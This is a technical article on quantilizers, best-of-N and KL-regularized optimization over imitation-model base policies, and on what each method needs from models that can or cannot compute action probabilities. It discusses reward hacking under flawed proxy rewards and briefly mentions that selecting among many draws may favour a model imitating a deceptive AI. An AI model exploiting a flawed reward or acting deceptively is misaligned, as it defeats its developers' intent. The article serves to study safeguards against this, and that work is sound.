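# Imitation models with and without computable action probabilities as the base for quantilizers and KL-regularized optimization

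## Imitation models, action probabilities and limited optimization

In imitation learning, a model learns to act from recorded examples of someone else acting, such as a person steering a robot arm or answering questions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over the possible actions a for each situation, or state, s. A developer who wants better behavior than the demonstrators showed can then optimize the policy against a numerical score. Such scores rarely capture everything the developer cares about, and optimizing a flawed score hard tends to produce actions that score well but are bad. Limited optimization methods, such as quantilization and KL-regularized optimization, improve on the imitation model while keeping the result close to it. In both methods, closeness depends on how likely an action has become compared with how likely it was under the imitation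 model. This is awkward because many modern imitation models produce actions readily but offer no practical way to compute a given action's probability.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained to imitate people has three possible answers to a request. The model gives the first two answers with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer has to rely on a reward that gives weight 0.6 to quality and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature on which the third answer scores very well, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward correctly ranks the first answer above the second. But an optimizer that simply maximizes the reward always returns the third answer, with quality 0.4, while the imitation model averages 0.74. The only available warning sign is the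 imitation model's low probability for the third answer, which reflects how rarely people gave it.

The base policy is the imitation model that the optimizer starts from, and π0(a|s) is the probability it assigns to action a in state s. In the example, s is the request and a is a whole answer.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by a utility function, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and draws an action at random from that fraction. With q = 0.5 in the example, the third answer ranks highest and contributes 0.02, the first answer supplies the other 0.48, and the second drops out. Dividing by 0.5 to make the probabilities sum to one gives 0.96 for the first answer and 0.04 for the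 third. Average quality rises to 0.88.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the quantilizer formally. Every action above the cut-off gets probability π0(a|s)/q, the action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a plain maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take.

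The cap on probabilities leads directly to a cap on harm. Let c(s,a) be a hidden cost, zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum over actions of its probability for each action times c(s,a). Each of those probabilities is at most π0(a|s)/q, so

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base policy.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is, but the developer has to believe that it is small on average under the base policy. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to believe this: teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but they should not overlook mistakes they often make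 themselves. Taylor also proved a converse, that no strategy gets more expected utility than the quantilizer while respecting the same cap on how much likelier any action may become.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the condition that costs are never negative. If an action's unlisted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a large benefit may offset a disaster in the base policy's average, and a quantilizer may keep the disaster and drop the benefit. Carey shows that no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee in that setting, while pure imitation keeps one. Repeated quantilizing also weakens the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges in its announcement. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each of ten steps with q = 0.5 can make a sequence of actions 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the base policy would.

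### KL-regularized optimization

The other method imposes no cut-off and charges a price for departing from the base policy. The yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log-ratio log π(a|s) − log π0(a|s) over actions drawn from the new policy π. In each state the optimizer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Q(s,a)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s)),

where E is the average over actions from π. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which for a single answer is just its reward. The number β, greater than zero, sets the price of each unit of divergence. The best policy has a simple form:

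π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z*(s), or π*(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

Z*(s) is the sum of the numerator over all actions, and dividing by it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy is nearly the same as the base policy when β is large, and depends mainly on value when β is small.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective and rearranging gives β log Z*(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Dymetman traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen and Todorov in 2005 and 2007, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

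Actions of equal value therefore keep the relative odds they had under the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this for language models. If two answers earn the same reward and the base policy makes one three times as likely as the other, so does the optimal policy. When an agent acts over many steps, the penalty accumulates along with the reward. For control, *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) defines Q so that it subtracts β times the log-ratio at every later step, which lowers the value of an action that leads to later departures from the base policy. If the base policy gives an action probability zero, any policy that takes it with positive probability has infinite divergence from the base policy.

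Applied to the three answers, the two methods give these results:

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
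| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Both methods help in moderation and do damage when the developer optimizes too hard. Choosing q = 0.05 guarantees that no answer becomes more than 20 times as likely as before, but choosing β = 0.005 sets no such limit, and the bad answer becomes about 35 times as likely. The KL penalty restrains the average log-ratio, so a few actions can still become much more likely. If values span a known range R, no action can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely, but with these numbers that cap is roughly 8 × 10^13, which is too high to offer any protection. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that exploit flawed rewards, lists both methods among the known countermeasures and notes a drawback for each: distance from a safe policy may have little to do with risk, and it is hard to judge how good is "good enough".

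### What an imitation model can return

The KL objective contains log π0(a|s), so an optimizer that evaluates it directly needs the probability the base policy assigns to an action. Only some imitation models can compute this probability.

A model with an explicit density returns the normalized probability of any action, or the probability density if actions are continuous. Autoregressive models, such as language models, build an action one token at a time and multiply the probabilities of each token given the earlier ones. Using this method for robots requires dividing smooth movements into discrete steps, which loses some precision. A Gaussian-mixture policy avoids this by outputting the centers, widths and weights of several bell curves, which can be used to calculate the density at any point. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) uses a Gaussian-mixture policy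 built on a recurrent network as one of its baselines.

Normalizing flows are more flexible. They pass an action through a chain of invertible steps that turn it into Gaussian noise. *RoMAN-Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses steps that subtract a shift from each part of the action and divide by a scale. The exact log-probability density of the action is then the log-density of the resulting noise minus the sum of the logarithms of all the scales, because rescaling changes density by a known factor. Every step must be invertible and have a volume change that is easy to compute, which *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) counts as a limit on the architecture. Producing an action in *RoMAN-Flow* is also slow because the inverse runs sequentially, whereas scoring an existing action takes one parallel pass.

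A model with an unnormalized density returns an energy E(s,a), which is low for actions that resemble the demonstrations. The probability of an action is exp(−E(s,a))/Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum or integral of exp(−E(s,a)) over every possible action in that state. Z(s) can't be computed exactly when actions have many dimensions. Implicit Behavioral Cloning, a 2021 method for robots, uses this kind of model. Because Z(s) cancels, a user can tell that one action is seven times as likely as another in the same state, but not how likely either one is.

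Implicit samplers produce actions without giving their probabilities. The standard example is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which passes random noise through a neural network and returns the output. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, explain that the probability of an output is intractable because computing it requires finding all the noise that leads to a given region of outputs, integrating over it, and then differentiating the result in many dimensions. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the output, the outputs lie on a surface with no volume, and, as *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out for GANs, the density does not exist.

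Diffusion policies, now common in robotics, count as samplers in practice. They start from Gaussian noise and turn it into an action through a series of learned denoising steps. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) describes both diffusion policies and the closely related flow-matching policies as functions that turn noise z into an action a = G(s,z). A flow-matching policy moves noise to an action along a continuous path, and its density can be recovered by tracking how volume changes along that path, but this takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues accordingly say only that these policies lack exact likelihoods that are easy to compute. The categories also overlap because autoregressive, mixture and flow models all generate samples as well as probabilities.

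### Behavioral cloning and adversarial imitation

An imitation model described as behaviorally cloned may or may not be able to return action probabilities, because the term describes how the model was trained. Behavioral cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. For a model with an explicit density, this usually means maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to maximize the sum of log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. *X-IL* (2025), a framework for comparing imitation methods, reserves the term for a Gaussian policy trained this way. Other authors also apply it to diffusion policies, which learn by removing noise from demonstrated actions.

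Cloning has a well-known weakness. A small error takes the policy to a state that the demonstrations cover poorly, where it makes a larger error, and so on. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, responded with a method, GAIL, that compares whole courses of behavior. It rests on the occupancy measure,

ρπ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σt γ^t P(st = s | π),

which says how often policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with visits at later times t counting for less because γ is below one. Expected total reward depends on a policy only through this quantity. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the expert's reward, whatever the reward happens to be.

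In GAIL, the current policy acts in the environment and produces state-action pairs. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell those pairs from the expert's. GAIL then updates the policy to make its pairs harder to tell from the expert's, and the process repeats. With an ideal discriminator, this reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid body, it reached expert performance with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of expert performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning did better than GAIL when there were few demonstrations.

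A GAIL policy usually has computable action probabilities, even though GAIL is closely related to GANs, whose generators typically produce samples without a computable density. The policy update in Ho and Ermon's algorithm uses the gradient of log π(a|s), so the policy must have a computable action density, such as a Gaussian whose mean and width are output by a network. The occupancy measure has no computable density because it includes the probability of reaching each state, which depends on how the environment responds, and the algorithm learns about the environment only by acting in it. The counterpart of a GAN's generator is therefore the policy and the environment together. The log-ratio in the KL objective compares two policies in the same state, so it requires only π(a|s), which the usual sort of GAIL policy can supply. These probabilities may still not match the demonstrator's own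 action frequencies.

Whether an optimizer can use a given imitator depends on what the optimizer requires and what the imitator returns. A quantilizer can work without action probabilities by ranking a batch of samples and choosing among the best. A KL-regularized optimizer's objective includes those probabilities, so when they are unavailable it may have to estimate them, bound them or find a way around them. For each pairing, one also has to ask how much safety or performance is lost when an approximation replaces the true probability.

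## What each optimization method needs from the base policy

### Quantilizing with samples alone

A q-quantilizer doesn't need a model that can compute action probabilities, even though its definition refers to the probability π0(a|s) of every action. A developer who has only a sampler can choose N so that k = qN is a whole number, draw N actions from the base policy in the current state, rank them by utility, and return one of the top k at random.

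The cap on probabilities then holds exactly, and the proof is short. Each draw equals a given action a with probability π0(a|s), and whatever the other draws are, the procedure returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/k. Adding up over the N draws gives

P(the procedure returns a) ≤ N · π0(a|s) · (1/k) = π0(a|s)/q.

The term π0(a|s) appears in the proof, but the developer never has to evaluate it. The bound holds for every N and any utility function. With continuous actions, the same argument applies to any set of actions instead of a single action. The quantilizer's cap on expected hidden cost therefore stays the same.

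Drawing too few actions hurts performance but doesn't change the cap. In the introduction's example, the three answers have base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the developer draws ten answers and picks at random from the top five, some batches will contain fewer than five copies of the first and third answers combined. The top five then include the second answer, which the ideal 0.5-quantilizer excludes. Overall, the first answer is chosen with probability 0.85, the second with 0.11 and the third with 0.04. Average quality is 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the ideal quantilizer. In both cases, the bad third answer is twice as likely as under the base policy.

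*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the same procedure differently, by looking for the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty on probability ratios above some limit M. With a heavy enough penalty, the optimal policy draws from the top 1/M of the base policy, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The paper measures success by win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy. In its bound, a mistaken reward model lowers the win rate by at most about M times the model's error rate on pairs of ordinary answers, and having only N draws lowers it by about 1/N, so extra draws can only tighten the bound.

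They also state that the finite procedure is within 1/N of the ideal quantilizer in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event. That bound is too low. When the procedure keeps one draw out of N and no two actions tie, the distance is (1 − 1/N)^N, or 0.35 for N = 10. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, it is still roughly 0.04. The 1/N rate is correct for the win rate, and the cap on probabilities doesn't depend on either result.

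### Best-of-N as a quantilizer

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N draws, so it corresponds to k = 1, or q = 1/N. It makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. Best-of-10 and an ideal 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same cap of 10 on this increase, but best-of-10 has a lower KL divergence from the base policy.

To see why, suppose that actions are continuous and that no two have the same score. Let u be an action's rank, meaning the share of the base policy's probability that falls on actions scoring no higher. Under the base policy u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), and this is also the factor by which best-of-N changes the action's probability. The factor reaches N only at the very top of the ranking, whereas the ideal quantilizer applies its full factor of 1/q to everything it might return. The KL divergence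 is the average of the logarithm of the factor. For the highest of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, so

KL(best-of-N ‖ base policy) = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 10 this gives 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with log 10 = 2.30 nats for the ideal 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer diverges more, but its average action is also better, at the 95th percentile of the base policy compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

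Many papers on language models quoted this formula as a general equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when the same output can be drawn more than once, the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N rises. They also show that if no output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For continuous actions without ties, the formula is exact.

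A sampler is thus enough to bound the KL divergence of best-of-N before drawing any samples. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimator for the discrete case, but it uses the base policy's probability for the output that best-of-N returned, which a pure sampler can't supply.

The factor-of-N cap applies to any rule that returns one of N draws from the base policy. Soft best-of-N, for example, picks one of the draws at random, favoring high rewards by an adjustable amount. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on its KL divergence from the base policy. In a toy calculation with a uniform base policy, the bound was tight at the two extremes, where the rule becomes plain sampling or plain best-of-N, and conservative in between. If the rule picks each draw with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), it approaches the KL-regularized optimum as N grows. But if that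 optimum makes some action 500 times as likely as the base policy does, no rule that picks from fewer than 500 draws can reproduce it.

### Sampling the KL-regularized optimum

The same limit applies to exact sampling from the optimum, π*(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β). The standard method is rejection sampling. Let Qmax be the highest value of Q(s,a) available in state s. The developer draws an action a from the base policy, accepts it with probability exp((Q(s,a) − Qmax)/β), and draws again if it is rejected. The probability of drawing and accepting a is proportional to π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β), so the accepted actions follow π* exactly. This again requires samples from the base policy but not the numerical value of π0(a|s).

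The trouble is the waiting time. Averaged over the base policy, the chance of acceptance is Z*(s)·exp(−Qmax/β), where Z*(s) is the normalizing sum from the introduction. The expected number of draws is therefore

exp(Qmax/β) / Z*(s),

which is also the factor by which the highest-valued action becomes more likely. For the three answers this comes to about 2 draws at β = 0.1 and about 35 at β = 0.005. In the worst case it approaches exp(R/β), where R is the range of values. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws for one action. A problem gets close to this figure if one action in a million has value 1 and all the others have value 0.

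The developer also has to know Qmax. If they know only that rewards never exceed 1, they have to accept each draw with probability exp((Q(s,a) − 1)/β), which keeps the result exact but slows sampling. The three answers then take about 70 draws at β = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^32 at β = 0.005.

A different penalty avoids the exponential. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace KL with the χ² divergence, which charges for the average square of the probability ratio and so punishes large ratios much more severely. The resulting policy is

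π(a|s) = π0(a|s) · max{0, (r(s,a) − λ(s))/β},

where r is the reward and λ(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in a straight line with reward. It can't exceed roughly Rmax/β, where Rmax is the largest possible reward, and up to logarithmic factors that is also the number of draws needed. Their algorithm estimates λ(s) from one batch of rewards and then runs rejection sampling on a second batch. They count log-probabilities as part of the access an algorithm may have, but this one uses only draws and rewards.

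On the three answers with β = 0.005, the χ² formula gives the bad third answer probability 0.12, while the KL formula gives it 0.69. The same β doesn't impose the same strictness in both formulas, but the comparison does show how much of the damage at small β comes from the exponential in the KL formula. Huang and colleagues add a statistical reason to prefer χ². When the reward model is imperfect, the KL-regularized policy can fall short of the best achievable guarantee whatever the value of β.

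### Training a policy with a KL penalty

Rejection sampling incurs its cost at every decision. The usual alternative is to train a new policy π once and let it act on its own afterwards. In a single state, training tries to increase the average, over actions drawn from π, of

Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) + β log π0(a|s).

A training step draws an action from the current π, computes this quantity, and makes the action more or less likely depending on how the quantity compares with the average. The value Q comes from a reward model or a learned estimate. The developer designs π and can ensure that it outputs log π(a|s). The last term is harder to obtain because it requires the base policy's log-probability for an action that the *new* policy picked.

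Samples from the base policy may never include the action whose probability we need. Suppose π often takes an action that the base policy takes once in a million tries. A thousand draws from the base policy will almost certainly not include it, and a count of zero gives an estimated log-probability of minus infinity. If the action does appear once, the estimated probability is one in a thousand, which overestimates the log-probability by 6.9 nats. With continuous actions, the exact action never recurs. Optimization makes the problem worse because it moves π toward high-valued actions, including ones the base policy rarely takes.

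When an agent acts repeatedly, the same term appears at every later step, again evaluated at actions drawn from the new policy. A wrong log-probability in one state therefore also affects the values of the states that lead to it.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues use a planner as the base policy. Because it is slow to query, they train an explicit policy to stand in for it and measure the penalty against the stand-in. A developer with a pure sampler could do the same, but only by fitting the stand-in π̂ to minimize KL(π0 ‖ π̂), which is maximum likelihood on samples from the base policy π0. Minimizing the reverse, KL(π̂ ‖ π0), requires log π0 at the stand-in's actions, which a pure sampler doesn't provide. Serra-Gomez and colleagues can try both directions because they store the planner's output as a Gaussian, which has a computable density.

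The optimum against a stand-in is proportional to π̂(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β). If the stand-in overstates an action's base probability a hundredfold, that action ends up a hundred times too likely relative to other actions, whatever the value of β. The loss of performance may still be modest. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy's regularized value falls short of the best possible by exactly β times its accumulated, discounted KL divergence from π*. For a single decision, if every log-probability from the stand-in is within ε of the truth, that divergence is at most 2ε. At β = 0.1, errors of up to half a nat therefore reduce regularized value by at most 0.1. A stand-in trained on samples may well be that accurate for common actions, but its training data doesn't ensure the same accuracy for rare ones. Using a classifier to estimate the log-ratio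 directly from samples leads to related difficulties.

The developer can also train without the term by drawing actions from the base policy, weighting each by exp(Q(s,a)/β), and fitting π to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood. This doesn't require log π0, and with unlimited data it recovers π*. But the weights are the same exponentials that slow down rejection sampling. When β is small, a few draws carry nearly all the weight, and actions that are never drawn contribute nothing to the fit.

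### Actions the base policy never takes

If a trained policy gives any positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base policy, the KL divergence is infinite. Carey proves that the guarantee on hidden costs also disappears, so the policy's performance has no lower bound, even if the demonstrations were perfectly adequate.

To prove this, suppose the hidden cost is m for the action in question and zero for everything else. The base policy never takes the action, so its expected hidden cost is zero for every m, and the demonstrations give no information about how large m is. If the new strategy takes the action with probability 0.001, its expected hidden cost is 0.001·m, which has no upper bound because m can be arbitrarily large.

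Carey concludes that an algorithm that returns one definite action has no guarantee when actions are continuous, because every individual action has probability zero under a base policy with a density. This holds even if the objective includes an imitation term, as when the algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. A quantilizer also returns an action that had probability zero in advance, but it has a guarantee because it chooses at random. For any *set* of actions, its probability of choosing an action in that set is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

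Selecting from a batch of base-policy draws can't violate the condition, because the base policy produced everything in the batch. This matters most for imitators whose outputs lie on a thin surface inside a larger space, like the GAN generators in the introduction. A newly trained Gaussian policy would put nearly all its probability off that surface, so its KL divergence from the base policy would be infinite. Best-of-N on the same generator avoids this problem.

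Explicit models tend to have the opposite property. A Gaussian gives every action a positive density, so the theorem never strictly applies to it, and the penalty for a strange action is large but finite. At ten standard deviations from the mean, the log-density is 50 nats below its peak. With β = 0.1, 5 units of extra reward would offset that difference, and a badly flawed reward function might well assign that much to a strange action. The density that far out mostly reflects the Gaussian's shape, since the training data contains no demonstrations there.

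### Energies and the missing constant

An energy-based imitator falls between these cases. It returns E(s,a), from which log π0(a|s) = −E(s,a) − log Z(s), and nobody knows Z(s). For a choice within one state, the missing constant does no harm. The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to exp(−E(s,a) + Q(s,a)/β), and the Metropolis method can sample from it with ratios alone. The method starts from some action a, proposes a small random change to a′, and moves there with probability

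min{1, exp(E(s,a) − E(s,a′) + (Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a))/β)}.

If it doesn't move, it stays at a for another round. After enough rounds, the actions it visits follow the target distribution. Z(s) cancels because each round compares actions within one state. Setting Q to zero produces draws from the base policy, which a developer can then quantilize. Running enough rounds can be a serious problem, because small changes may take very long to cross from one cluster of good actions to another. A cap on the quantilizer's probabilities then holds relative to the distribution the rounds actually produced, which may differ from the base policy.

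Training with a penalty also works for a single decision. Replacing log π0(a|s) with −E(s,a) adds β log Z(s) to the score of every action in the state, so the preferences between actions stay the same.

Over several steps it does change preferences, because the agent's actions now determine which states it reaches. The correct penalized reward at each step is r − β log π(a|s) + β log π0(a|s). Since −E(s,a) equals log π0(a|s) + log Z(s), the substitution gives

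r − β log π(a|s) − β E(s,a) = [correct penalized reward] + β log Z(s).

The agent collects a bonus of β log Z(s) for each visit to state s, whatever it does there. Suppose the left of two paths leads to a state with Z = 1 and the right one to a state with Z = 20. At β = 0.5, the bonuses are 0 and 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5. If the left path earns a real reward of 1 and the two are otherwise equal, the agent prefers the wrong path by 0.5. With no discounting and a base policy that picks each path half the time, the correct optimal policy goes left 88 percent of the time, but the distorted one does so only 27 percent of the time.

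Changing β doesn't remove the distortion, because the bonus multiplies the odds of the right path in the optimal policy by exp(β log 20/β), which is 20 for every β. A large Z(s) also doesn't mean that the demonstrators liked the state. Adding any function of the state alone to the energy changes Z(s) by an arbitrary factor without changing any action probability, so training that only compares actions within a state doesn't determine Z(s). Even a Z that is the same in every state can distort the policy if episodes vary in length, since Z above one rewards the agent for prolonging an episode and Z below one rewards it for finishing early.

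Averaging over samples gets around the unknown constant. The best achievable regularized value of a state is

V*(s) = β log Σa π0(a|s) · exp(Q*(s,a)/β),

as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* sets out, where Q* is the reward plus the discounted V* of the next state. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, write the sum as an average of exp(Q/β) over actions drawn from the base policy, which in their setting may itself come from behavioral cloning. In that form a developer can estimate it from draws, with no need for log π0 or Z(s).

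Rare actions make the estimate unreliable when β is small. For example, if one action in a million has value 1, the rest have value 0, and β = 0.05, the true V* is 0.31, nearly all of it from the rare action. A thousand draws will almost always miss that action and give an estimate of exactly zero. At β = 0.1 the same action hardly matters, because V* is only about 0.002.

### Ratios over a sequence of actions

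Long sequences are a problem for quantilizers too, because the 1/q factors from repeated quantilizing multiply. Twenty steps at q = 0.5 can make a sequence up to 2^20 times as likely as it is under the base policy, a factor of a little over one million.

Suppose a machine sets a switch to left or right once a minute, the base policy picks each half the time, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-minute patterns opens a valve that should stay shut. The base policy opens the valve about once in a million runs. An agent that quantilizes each minute's choice with q = 0.5 never makes any single choice more than twice as likely, but it could open the valve on every run if its utility function favors that pattern. This can happen because the cost comes from the whole pattern of choices. If each step instead has its own separate cost, and earlier actions don't affect later situations, the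 agent's expected total cost is at most twice the base policy's.

With explicit probabilities on both sides, an agent can keep count. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of action probabilities and of the environment's responses, and the responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio. What remains is the running total of log-ratios,

L = Σt [log π(at|st) − log π0(at|st)].

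If L never exceeds a budget B on any possible path, no sequence becomes more than exp(B) times as likely as under the base policy. The agent enforces this by limiting the ratio at each step to exp(B − L), where L is the total before that step. For an overall factor of 10, the budget is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Three steps at a ratio of 2 use 2.08 nats, which limits the ratio at the fourth step to 1.25. When L reaches B, the agent must follow the base policy exactly. An action less likely than under the base policy has a negative log-ratio, so taking it lowers L and frees some of the budget.

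A sampler supplies actions but not the probabilities needed to compute this sum. A trained policy's ratio differs from one action to the next, so the developer can't tell whether a step used a small part of the budget or all of it. Estimating the ratio for the whole sequence by counting samples is impractical when the base policy produces that sequence once in a million runs. A sampled quantilizer, however, guarantees a ratio of at most 1/q by construction, so the developer can subtract log(1/q) from the budget for each quantilized step and stop quantilizing when the budget runs out. In the example, that would permit three steps at q = 0.5, with the base policy choosing the other 17 actions.

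One can also quantilize whole sequences by drawing N of them, ranking them and returning one from the top. By the earlier proof, the ratio for the entire sequence is then at most 1/q. This is simple for a language model, since an answer is a sequence of tokens and nothing in the outside world responds until the answer is complete. A robot would need an accurate simulator to produce the N sequences. If chance events are involved, a sequence that went well in simulation may also go differently in reality.

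### Whether the extra draws are worthwhile

Quantilizers are therefore easy to build on top of a generative model, but the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that they add little. Nobody can write down a distribution of safe actions by hand, so the natural base policy is a model trained on human text and prompted to continue as a good, capable person attempting the task. A single draw from this model is about as safe as such a person and no more capable, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

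Taking the best of many draws makes it more likely that the selected output comes from the model imitating a biologist on the best day of their career, or a biologist more gifted than anyone alive. It also makes it more likely that the output comes from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist. Any gain in power comes from moving toward outputs to which the base policy assigns low probability, which also weakens the guarantee. The post also objects to the amount of computing power required. Selecting the top fraction q provides log2(1/q) bits of optimization and takes about 1/q draws, so a thousand draws provide roughly ten bits. Using a larger model, or training one for longer, may be a better use of the computing power.

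One commenter replied that the post should have compared quantilizers with optimizers that aren't built on a generative model. In the commenter's view, quantilizers are meant to be safer than those optimizers when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected unsafe training data to be a bigger problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety. On this view, the ten bits are irrelevant, and the cap is useful because a plain maximizer has none. That seems right, but it restricts quantilizers to tasks that a good human-like model already performs acceptably at least once in every few hundred tries.

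As the introduction explained, the guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits, while hidden costs only have to be small on average under the base policy. Another commenter and the post's author had this backwards. The commenter warned that the guarantee requires a bound on each action's hidden cost, and the author doubted that useful bounds exist.

The replies also contain two ideas for replacing many draws with one. A developer could train a student model on outputs that have already passed the filter. If the training data includes rewards, the developer could instead train a generative model to produce an action for a requested reward level, then request a reward in the top 5 percent. However, the proof of the 1/q cap relies on returning an action drawn from the base policy, and neither method does that. The student may assign probability to actions that had none in the filtered data,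 and the reward-conditioned model has to extrapolate when the requested reward is unusually high. To check whether the cap still holds, the developer would need explicit densities for both the new model and the base policy, which repeated sampling does not require.

### Methods and kinds of access

The table sets each method against the three kinds of base policy.

| Method | Explicit density | Unnormalized density | Sampler only |
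|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer or best-of-N on a batch of draws | Works, using draws from the model | Works once Metropolis sampling supplies the draws | Works, with an exact 1/q cap |
| Exact sampling of the KL-regularized optimum | Rejection sampling, up to exp(R/β) draws | Metropolis sampling, with no need for Z(s) | Rejection sampling, up to exp(R/β) draws |
| Training with a KL penalty, single decision | Works directly | Works, because log Z(s) is the same for every action | Needs a stand-in, an estimated log-ratio or weighted samples |
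| Training with a KL penalty, many steps | Works directly | Adds a false bonus of β log Z(s) per visit | Needs a stand-in, an estimated log-ratio or weighted samples |
| Capping the ratio over a whole sequence | Add up the log-ratios and stop at the budget | The total is off by the sum of log Z(s) | Charge log(1/q) per quantilized step, or quantilize whole sequences |

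## What can be recovered from samples alone

A developer who can sample from the base policy but can't compute its action probabilities can still estimate the log-ratio in the KL penalty. They can draw as many samples as they like from the base policy and the policy being optimized, then usually train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

### Estimating the log-ratio with a classifier

Suppose the developer mixes equal numbers of samples from two distributions, p and q, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives each sample x a score d(x), which implies a probability of e^d/(1 + e^d) that x came from p. Logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Adding the averages for the two groups gives

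E_p[log(1 + e^(−d(x)))] + E_q[log(1 + e^(d(x)))].

If the network is flexible enough to give d any value at each x, training can minimize the loss at one point at a time. The part of the loss that depends on d(x) is p(x)·log(1 + e^(−d)) + q(x)·log(1 + e^d), and its derivative with respect to d is

(q(x)·e^d − p(x)) / (1 + e^d).

The derivative is zero when e^d = p(x)/q(x), so the best score is d(x) = log p(x) − log q(x). If p is the new policy and q is the base policy, this is the log-ratio in the KL penalty. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that the result needs no normalizing constant. If the developer uses c times as many samples from p as from q, every score rises by log c, which the developer can easily subtract.

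The classifier has to see actions from both policies in the same states. If each policy acts on its own, the policies also visit different states, and the score includes this difference. Suppose the new policy visits a state four times as often as the base policy and, when there, is twice as likely to take a certain action. The classifier's ideal score for this pair is log 8, but the log-ratio of the action probabilities is only log 2. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the general correction, which subtracts the log-ratio of the state frequencies. Sometimes the developer wants the combined ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize differences between occupancy measures and use a discriminator to estimate them.

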